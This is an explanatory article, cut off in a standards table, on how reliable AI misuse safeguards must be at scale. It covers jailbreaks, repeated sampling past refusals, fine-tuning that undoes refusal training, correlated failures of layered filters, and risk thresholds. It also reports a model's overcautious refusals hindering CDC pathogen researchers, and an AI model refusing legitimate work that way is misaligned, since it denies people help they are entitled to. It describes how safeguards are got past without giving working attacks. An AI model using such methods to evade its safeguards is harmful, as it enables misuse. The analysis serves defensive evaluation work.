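# How reliable safeguards against AI misuse must be when a dangerous capability is widely available

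## What does it mean for a misuse safeguard to be reliable enough?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to use an AI system for harm. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, ban accounts, and reserve some abilities for people whose identity they have checked. None of these works every time. Whether a safeguard is reliable enough depends on how often it fails and on facts outside the safeguard, such as how many people try to get past it and how much damage one success does.

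Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 harmful attempts. If a hundred people try to use the system for petty fraud, one gets through and somebody loses a few hundred dollars. If a million people try, the same safeguard lets 10,000 through. If the harm is an epidemic, a single success among the first hundred attempts is a catastrophe.

### Dual-use capabilities

Most dangerous capabilities of AI systems are dual-use, meaning that they help both legitimate users and people who intend harm. If developers left these capabilities out of their models to prevent misuse, legitimate users would lose them too.

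In cybersecurity, the plainest case is the search for software flaws, which lets maintainers repair them but also lets intruders who find them first break in. OpenAI tried to separate these uses when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could use a flaw. Defenders also want these demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, so OpenAI gives a small group of testers fuller access.

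In biology, too, the information used to make a weapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine, according to Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that training on texts about pathogens lets a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. It adds that removing all such texts would make the model much less useful for medicine and science.

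*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive capability is not necessarily a dangerous one. Novices, trained experts and state laboratories start with different knowledge, money and equipment, and a model matters to the extent that it supplies what they lack. A model can supply most of a cyberattack, which can run entirely online. A biological attack also takes materials and laboratory work, which a model cannot provide.

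### How a capability becomes widely replicated

A developer can make a capability widely available by running a single model on its own computers and letting millions of users send it requests. Every request goes through the same safeguards, so the developer can fix a weakness for everyone at once. A way around the safeguards also works for everyone who learns of it until the developer fixes the weakness.

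Replication also happens when several developers reach the same level of capability. Each company sets its own rules, and its safeguards govern only the requests it receives, so a person turned away by one can try another. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, on Boko Haram militants who used the products of five companies (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's tools), in part for weapons engineering.

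The loosest form of replication is copying the model itself. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without going through a provider. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief much the same access, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its strategy, lists protecting the weights among its measures against misuse. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is easier with open-weight models than with others.

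### The main kinds of safeguard

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts current practices by whether they act on the model, its deployment, or the decision to release it. Measures that act directly on a user's request or account fall into the first two categories.

After a model has acquired its general abilities, refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. This behavior is part of the model, so it needs no separate system, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum reports that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of data) with a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training. Refusal training therefore works only while the developer controls who may retrain the model. It also works only on requests that look harmful from the conversation itself.

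Classifiers are separate programs, often language models themselves, that score the user's requests (input classifiers) or the model's replies (output classifiers). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the AI developer Anthropic in which the output classifier updates its score with every word fragment and can cut a reply off partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. It runs classifiers that use little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more. Classifiers need a workable definition of forbidden content. They must also sit between the user and the model, which only the party that runs the model can guarantee.

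Offline monitoring is the review of stored conversations by software or staff. Reviewers can find patterns across many exchanges that a real-time filter misses, but keeping the logs reduces users' privacy somewhat. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether an alarm leads to a timely intervention.

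An account ban is one such intervention. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. A ban does little if the user can quickly open a new account. Identity checks, which banks and AI companies call "know your customer", are meant to make that difficult. They need verification that is hard to fool, and they are less effective if a reseller offers the same model without checking identity.

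Vetted access limits the most sensitive abilities to approved users. Under *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, trustworthiness and intended use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for its upper tier, answered 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. Members of the lower tier use Sol without its outer cyber filters, and that version still answered only 2%, which suggests that most refusals of these requests come from the model's own training. Vetting works if the developer judges applicants correctly and approved users keep their accounts secure, since anyone who steals an account gains its owner's access.

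Clifford concludes in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GovAI overview for policymakers, that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. Developers therefore use them in layers, hoping that an attempt that gets past one will be stopped by another.

### Terms for describing what a safeguard achieves

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field, and Sharma and colleagues write that this in effect turns the model into a version without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define it more mechanically, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would with unrestricted access.

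Access routes are the ways to reach a capability, such as a particular provider, product, reseller or copy of the weights. Coverage is the share of harmful attempts made through routes where the safeguard is in force. Scope is the range of harmful requests the safeguard was built to catch. Some developers use "coverage" to mean scope, but the two fail in different ways. A filter for questions about biological weapons may cover every user of a product but do nothing against fraud. The same filter may work very well within its scope and still have low coverage, because most of the people it was meant to stop use another company's model.

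Added risk is the risk with the AI system available minus the risk without it. Researchers also call it uplift or marginal risk, depending on the comparison they choose. That choice matters a lot, and CSIS recommends comparing a model with the tools a given actor already has. It also cites two biology findings that show how a model's effect can differ between planning and execution. In a study of planning, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial of execution with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task.

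A safeguard's effectiveness is the share of the added risk that it removes on the routes it covers. Residual risk is the added risk that remains with all safeguards in place. A safeguard is reliable enough when residual risk stays below a risk threshold, the highest level that a developer, a regulator or society will accept. Clymer and colleagues likewise aim to show that, with safeguards in place, the expected large-scale harm from the system stays below a stated level.

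### Why the share of blocked prompts does not measure risk

Testers can most easily measure the share of harmful test prompts that a safeguard blocks. This share is useful for comparing two versions of a filter, but it does not convert into a level of risk.

Serious harm often takes many steps. According to Sharma and colleagues, a non-expert carrying out a complex scientific process would need dependable information from a model, because they could not check it themselves. The model would also have to help with the great majority of the questions that come up and give detailed, specific answers. A universal jailbreak meets these conditions, but an occasional leak does not. Two safeguards could therefore each block 99% of test prompts and offer very different protection. If the wording that gets past the first works for only one question, it yields a single answer. If the wording that gets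 past the second works for any question, that safeguard offers almost no protection from a person who knows it. Sharma and colleagues' conditions best fit novices in biology. A skilled hacker can check code by running it, so isolated answers may be more useful to them.

A fixed list of prompts also doesn't account for persistence. People who fail try again, compare notes and buy methods from one another. Clymer and colleagues would therefore have a red team, people paid or rewarded to defeat the safeguards, record how much time they spend and how many harmful requests they get fulfilled in that time. A table of blocked prompts may look the same whether a barrier takes ten minutes or three months to get past. It also barely reflects the effect of bans and identity checks, which are meant to make each new attempt harder.

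The share of attempts blocked in testing also doesn't measure how many people outside the test will attempt misuse, how capable they are, or what alternatives they have. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks which measurements of a safeguard would make it possible to set a threshold for a given level of risk. Evidence from actual use could help, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that there is little of it and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

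### Why the model alone cannot settle what is safe

Counting a model's harmful answers, however accurately, requires deciding which answers are harmful, and that often can't be judged from the text alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their leading example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures its reader to a malicious page. The email may read like an ordinary note about an urgent deadline, because the malicious content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Likewise, they argue, most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about bioengineering in general, so a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist could not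 help any bioengineer.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output, such as at the email scanner. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, above all child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket rule, arguing that some interventions do make sense at the level of the model. The phishing case is hard to answer because the request does not contain the decisive fact. The biological case has held up only in part. It rests on the claims that the relevant information is already on the internet and that the laboratory work is the hard part. The protocol study that CSIS cites weakens the first claim, and the laboratory trial supports the second.

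Developers can narrow the gap by judging requests in more detail. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing each request on several dimensions that bear on whether it favours attack or defence, rather than refusing by topic. Coarser rules hinder people with legitimate purposes. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

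Narayanan and Kapoor expected better results from looking at whole accounts, since hundreds of queries reveal more than one. This does help, but it does not always establish intent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days of use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In the five cases Anthropic described in detail, users had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. But they were working scientists, and the company could not say with certainty whether they intended harm.

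## How much harm gets through a good safeguard at very large scale?

A simple formula estimates how many added successes remain each year with a safeguard in place:

*residual successes per year = attempts per year × added success probability × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)*

The added success probability is the chance that an attempt succeeds with unrestricted help from a model, minus the chance that it succeeds without AI. A safeguard can remove risk only on the access routes where it applies, so its coverage and effectiveness multiply. If it covers 80% of attempts and removes half of the added risk from those attempts, it removes 40% of the added risk overall.

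An attempt here is a whole project, which may involve thousands of requests to a model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, count only cases in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The total damage is the number of successful attempts multiplied by the harm each one does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its estimates the same way, from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success.

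### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year at some harmful act. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so one succeeds in an average year. With an unrestricted model, the chance is 1%, so ten succeed, nine more than without AI.

A safeguard with full coverage and 99% effectiveness leaves 1% of those nine, or 0.09 a year. If successes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 8.6%. The table shows how the result changes with the other inputs.

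| Attempts per year | Coverage | Effectiveness | Added successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no safeguard | no safeguard | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 0.98 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 0.90 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.09 | 8.6% |

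When coverage falls from 100% to 90%, residual risk rises almost elevenfold. Nearly all of it then comes from the 100 attempts on routes the safeguard does not cover, which produce 0.9 successes a year, compared with 0.08 from the 900 attempts on covered routes. Even a perfect safeguard on the covered routes would barely lower the total, so a developer in this position would reduce risk far more by widening coverage.

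The last two rows show the effect of scale. If a safeguard improves from letting through 1% of the added risk to letting through 0.1%, but the number of attempts also grows tenfold, the residual risk stays the same.

These figures exclude the one success a year that happens without AI. A safeguard on a model can't prevent it, and a developer who reports only added risk leaves it out.

### What the simple formula leaves out

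The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a capable model may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the model in the example doubled the number of attempts to 2,000, there would be 20 successes a year, compared with one without the model, so it would add 19 rather than nine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies Murray and colleagues' method to nine kinds of cyberattack, provides some support for this concern. Its tentative estimates show AI raising total risk in seven of the nine. All four factors (attackers, attempts, success rates and damage) contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause.

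Attackers also differ in skill, and those most able to get past a safeguard may be the most likely to succeed afterwards. Suppose a safeguard in the example blocks 990 of the 1,000 attempts, but the ten that get through come from skilled people, each of whom gains a 20% chance of success. Those ten account for two of the nine added successes, so the safeguard has blocked 99% of attempts but removed only 78% of the added risk. Effectiveness therefore refers to the share of risk removed rather than the share of attempts blocked.

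Finally, coverage in the formula stays the same only if attackers do not switch providers after a safeguard stops them. Every figure in the table depends on that assumption.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

How much a given residual risk matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people attempt a million frauds a year, the model raises the success rate by one percentage point, and each success costs the victim $500. The model then adds 10,000 successful frauds and $5 million in losses a year. A fully deployed safeguard that is 99% effective reduces this to about 100 frauds and $50,000. The remaining victims are still harmed, but the yearly total will stay near its average, mostly between 80 and 120 frauds, so the developer can plan around it.

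Suppose each success is an epidemic. An average of 0.09 successes a year then means about one epidemic every eleven years, and a 59% chance of at least one within a decade. Most years would have none, but the damage from an epidemic would come all at once, so a 99% reduction can still leave an unacceptable risk. The reduction needed depends on the risk threshold.

Averages can hide the difference between many small losses and one rare, very large loss. A thousand losses of $1 million a year cost $1 billion in total. A 1% yearly chance of a single $100 billion loss costs the same on average, but there is no loss in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year society may be unable to recover. Murray and colleagues therefore simulate a range of outcomes instead of calculating only an average. Their method is meant to support claims such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage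 this year".

Rare harms also make it harder to find out whether a safeguard works. A developer whose fraud filter fails will see losses rise within weeks. In the catastrophic case, the chance of a year with no added successes is 91% under the safeguard with full coverage (0.09 added successes a year) and 37.5% under the one with 90% coverage (0.98). One such year is therefore only weak evidence that the better safeguard is in place. Several in a row would be stronger evidence, but the models and the attackers will have changed by then.

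### Repeated attempts

Within a single project, an attacker can send the same request many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses once may answer the next time. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and the chance of at least one success is:

*1 − (1 − q)^n*

If q, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% in a hundred tries, about 63% in a thousand, and more than 99% in five thousand. A tester who sends each request once would probably record this model as safe.

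The formula also applies to a whole user base. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, will produce about one harmful reply a day.

They also measured how often repeating a harmful question gets past a model's refusals. They put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models trained by their developers to refuse such requests. When they took each model's single most likely answer, four of the five gave a harmful reply to between 0.3% and 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 answers per question, those four had each given at least one harmful reply to between 18% and 74% of the questions. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 1.6% to 74%.

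These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because another language model judged which replies were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in every 10,000, a question that the model always refused would still have a 63% chance of at least one "harmful" reply among 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open how many of the extra successes under repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent replies that the scorer wrongly counts as successes. An informal check by hand in that study found success on 42% of the attackers' goals, compared with 50% from one automated scorer, which suggests that a good part of the effect is real.

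A single harmful reply is also far from enough to carry out an attack. If a project needs answers to 20 questions and each takes a thousand tries on average, the attacker has to send about 20,000 requests and pick out the good answers from thousands of refusals and mistakes. Repetition helps a novice in biology less than it helps a programmer, because the programmer can automate the checking and the novice cannot. Account bans also limit the number of tries. If a developer closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker whose requests each have a 0.1% chance of success has less than a one-in-ten chance of getting an answer before needing a new account.

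### Forecasting large deployments from small tests

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions, so the most important failures may be too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures.

Their method starts with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million may never produce that behavior in testing. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. The worst query in a sample of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-a-thousand case, and the worst in a sample of 100,000 is roughly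 a one-in-a-hundred-thousand case.

The researchers found that this growth is regular. After taking logarithms of the probabilities twice, they found that the highest values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. They then combined the predicted probabilities into an overall risk, using the repeated-attempts formula with a different probability for each try: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the elicitation probability of one query.

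The forecasts were tested on 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 queries and was compared with the actual results in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

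That accuracy is useful for an event that never occurred in the test, but it may be too coarse for a decision about release. Forecasts of overall risk from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20. In the worked example, an error of that size is the difference between 0.09 and 1.8 added successes a year. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because checking full replies would have taken far more resources. A smaller test with full replies gave accurate forecasts too.

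The conditions were also easier than those a developer faces after release. The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so the queries a model receives after release may be worse than any the developer sampled.

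Two studies from 2026 improve parts of this work. Angell and colleagues reduced the sampling needed to measure the probabilities themselves. They changed a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, then weighted each reply to correct for the change. If the unsafe version produces a reply a thousand times as often as the original, that reply counts as a thousandth of one. On their benchmarks, this matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to a model's internals, so developers can use it but most outside testers can't.

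Their results also showed that q depends heavily on how a question is worded. They reworded 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model, and the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question put to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in seven million to about one in 700. A test that uses one wording per question can therefore miss most of the risk. Measurements on 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst cases among the rest, but both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 questions, so this is weak evidence that such predictions would hold for new kinds of request.

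The other study, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), addresses how q varies between requests. Averaging q over requests can be badly misleading. If every request has a q of 0.1%, a thousand tries at each will succeed on about 63% of them. If one request in a hundred has a q of 10% and the rest have a q of zero, the average is still 0.1%, but a thousand tries at each will succeed on only 1% of requests.

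Estimating q separately for each request causes the opposite error when the test is small. A request with a true q of 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing in all of 100 tries. The tester then records q as zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues avoid this by estimating how q varies across the whole set of requests. Under their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), with α estimated from the test. If α is 0.4, each tenfold increase in tries reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value.

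They tested the model on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. They predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Estimating each request separately gave an average error of 12 points and almost always made the target look safer than it was. One attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it within 15 tries, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong about which attack is more dangerous.

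Researchers still disagree about how far such a curve can be extended. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow one fixed power law in tests with about 10,000 tries on medium-sized open-weight models. It attributes part of the apparent change in the curve to the few hardest prompts in a limited test set. A tenfold extrapolation like Feng and colleagues' therefore has good experimental support, but a millionfold one does not.

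### When layers of safeguards fail together

In principle, layering mediocre safeguards can bring the failure rate very low. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful attempts and fail independently, 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

This works only if the second layer stops 90% of the attempts that the first one missed, and the third stops 90% of those that got past both. But the attempts that the first layer missed are not typical. They may be the best disguised, and a disguise that gets past one filter may also get past the next. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the combined failure rate depends on whether the layers fail independently. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed on the same cases, they would all fail together 10%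 of the time, as often as a single layer. The paper is about methods for making AI systems behave as intended, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse safeguards.

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several components fail at the same time. For example, a flood that disables a power plant's main pump may also disable the backup pump in the same basement. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having backups, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on modeling them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that an increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of a plant fault's significance.

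Engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. Suppose that each of the three 90% layers fails 10% of the time, and that one in ten of those failures has a shared cause. The shared cause alone then defeats all three layers in 1% of attempts. Adding the cases where they fail separately brings the total to about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 1.01%. The developer can lower it much further only by removing the shared cause or adding a layer that does not have it.

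Separately built layers are not necessarily independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million inputs. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

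AI safeguards may share more than those students did. A developer may build its input classifier, output classifier and monitoring software from the same family of language models as the model they protect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses using AI to write, defend and test software, argues that stages drawn from the same models have the same blind spots. The comparison with misuse safeguards is reasonable, but it does not show how much their blind spots overlap. A text filter and an identity check probably overlap less, since clever wording does not help a person pass an identity check, but someone with a stolen vetted account may get past both.

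Testing can reveal that safeguard layers often fail together, but it can't prove that they never do so on very rare occasions. To show with 95% confidence that three layers fail together less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 representative attempts with no joint failure. Dung and Mai's rate of one in ten billion would require about 30 billion. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independent failure at such low rates, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

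Layers of safeguards can share a weakness, and an attacker will deliberately search for a single approach that defeats them all. Failure rates measured on ordinary harmful requests are therefore weak evidence of how well the layers would perform against such an attacker.

### Why a published jailbreak affects every user

A universal jailbreak creates the same problem across users. Once someone publishes one, the safeguard can fail for many attackers at once, whereas the worked example assumed that attempts succeed or fail independently. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teams to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would.

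Having more users makes it more likely that somebody finds a jailbreak, and it increases the number of people who can use it afterwards. Suppose that 1,000 people search for a universal jailbreak and each has an independent 0.1% chance of finding one in a year. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of them does. If the finder publishes the jailbreak instead of keeping it secret, all 1,000 people can get unrestricted help rather than just one.

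In the worked example, a safeguard with full coverage and 99% effectiveness still allows 0.09 added successes a year. If a public jailbreak disables it for a month, the unrestricted model adds 0.75 successes in that month, more than the working safeguard would let through in eight years. The number could be higher, because this estimate spreads attempts evenly over the year, and people who have been waiting for a way in may all act during that month. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer must estimate an upper limit on the risk over the next month or more if its safeguards suddenly stopped working.

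## How low must the remaining risk be, and what reduction follows?

Once a developer or regulator has decided how much harm to accept, the formula for residual successes can run backwards to show how good a safeguard has to be:

*required reduction factor = added risk without safeguards ÷ tolerable residual risk*

In the worked example, an unrestricted model adds nine successes a year. Suppose society will tolerate an average of 0.01 a year, or one added success in a century. The required factor is then 9 ÷ 0.01 = 900. Safeguards may leave at most 1/900 of the added risk, about 0.11%, so coverage multiplied by effectiveness must come to at least 99.89%. In general:

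*effectiveness ≥ (1 − 1/factor) ÷ coverage*

If coverage is lower than 1 − 1/factor, the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so no safeguard is effective enough. The table gives the minimum effectiveness needed to meet several limits, starting from the same nine added successes.

| Tolerable added successes per year | Required factor | At 100% coverage | At 99.9% coverage | At 99% coverage | At 90% coverage |
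|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 88.89% | 88.98% | 89.79% | 98.77% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 98.89% | 98.99% | 99.89% | impossible |
| 0.01 | 900 | 99.89% | 99.99% | impossible | impossible |
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 99.99% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

However good the safeguard, 90% coverage limits the reduction to a factor of 10, and 99% coverage to a factor of 100.

The required factor also rises when attempts increase or the model improves, so a safeguard that met the requirement last year may fall short this year even if it works as well as before. If attempts grow tenfold, the factor goes from 900 to 9,000. If a better model instead raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%, the added successes go from nine to 49 and the factor from 900 to 4,900.

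Setting a tolerable level of risk requires judging how much risk people should have to accept. Aviation and heavy industry have made such judgments for decades.

### Aviation's one in a billion

Regulators call an airliner failure condition catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. They want each such condition to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains where this figure came from in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers.

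British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit for Concorde, starting in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They therefore limited all system failures together to one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

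The figure rests on an observed accident rate, a rough percentage and an assumed round number. The FAA has kept it because safety in service has been acceptable. AI developers have no comparable record of misuse to start from, and nobody can yet check a target for AI against decades of use.

The limit is higher for less severe failures. It is about one in ten million per flight hour for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about one in 100,000 for one that significantly reduces safety margins. Each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of 100.

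The FAA does not accept a calculated probability on its own. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. For catastrophes that take two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must assume that the hidden failure has already happened and show that the other has a probability of no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.

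Both rules have a counterpart in misuse safeguards. A universal jailbreak that defeats every layer is a single failure with catastrophic results. If a jailbreak defeats only one layer and its finder keeps it secret, it is a hidden failure. A developer who followed the FAA's approach would assume that somebody already has such a jailbreak and ask whether the remaining layers would stop them.

### Tolerable risk in British industry

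Aviation's target limits how often equipment fails, whereas the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work activities, limits the risk to the people exposed. HSE traces its limits to the 1986 report of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who wrote the report, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

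HSE published the general version in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable for both groups. In 2025, HSE said it was moving this framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

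The stricter limit for the public is relevant to AI misuse because most victims of a misused model would be bystanders, many of whom never used the model or agreed to its release.

For accidents that kill many people at once, HSE proposes a separate limit: an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on a decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the installations, and ministers judged the risk there, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations.

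Suppose, for illustration, that each success in the worked example killed 50 people and that society applied HSE's limit. The tolerable rate would then be 0.0002 successes a year, the required reduction factor would be 45,000, and coverage would have to be at least 99.998%.

An operator that meets a limit may still have to reduce the risk further. British law requires those who create risks to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", as HSE explains. Engineers usually use the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which HSE treats as calling for the same tests. In the tolerable region, an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced this to two questions for operators of major chemical sites: what more can I do, and why have I not done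 it?

The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A £20 million measure that would prevent two deaths over a plant's life would therefore cost about six times its benefit and fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE's test requires operators to spend more relative to the benefit as the risk approaches the intolerable limit. The guidance mentioned ten times the benefit as a possible upper ratio, so an operator close to the limit might have to pay for the measure. HSE had not worked out how the ratio should change with risk.

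For an AI developer, the same approach would make a 900-fold reduction in risk a minimum. If one more classifier could halve the remaining risk at little cost, the developer would have to add it. If the safeguards fell short of a 900-fold reduction, the developer could not justify the shortfall by the cost of improving them.

### A factor of 900 on the IEC 61508 scale

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe rises too high. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), from a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, gives these values for systems that act only when something goes wrong:

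| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
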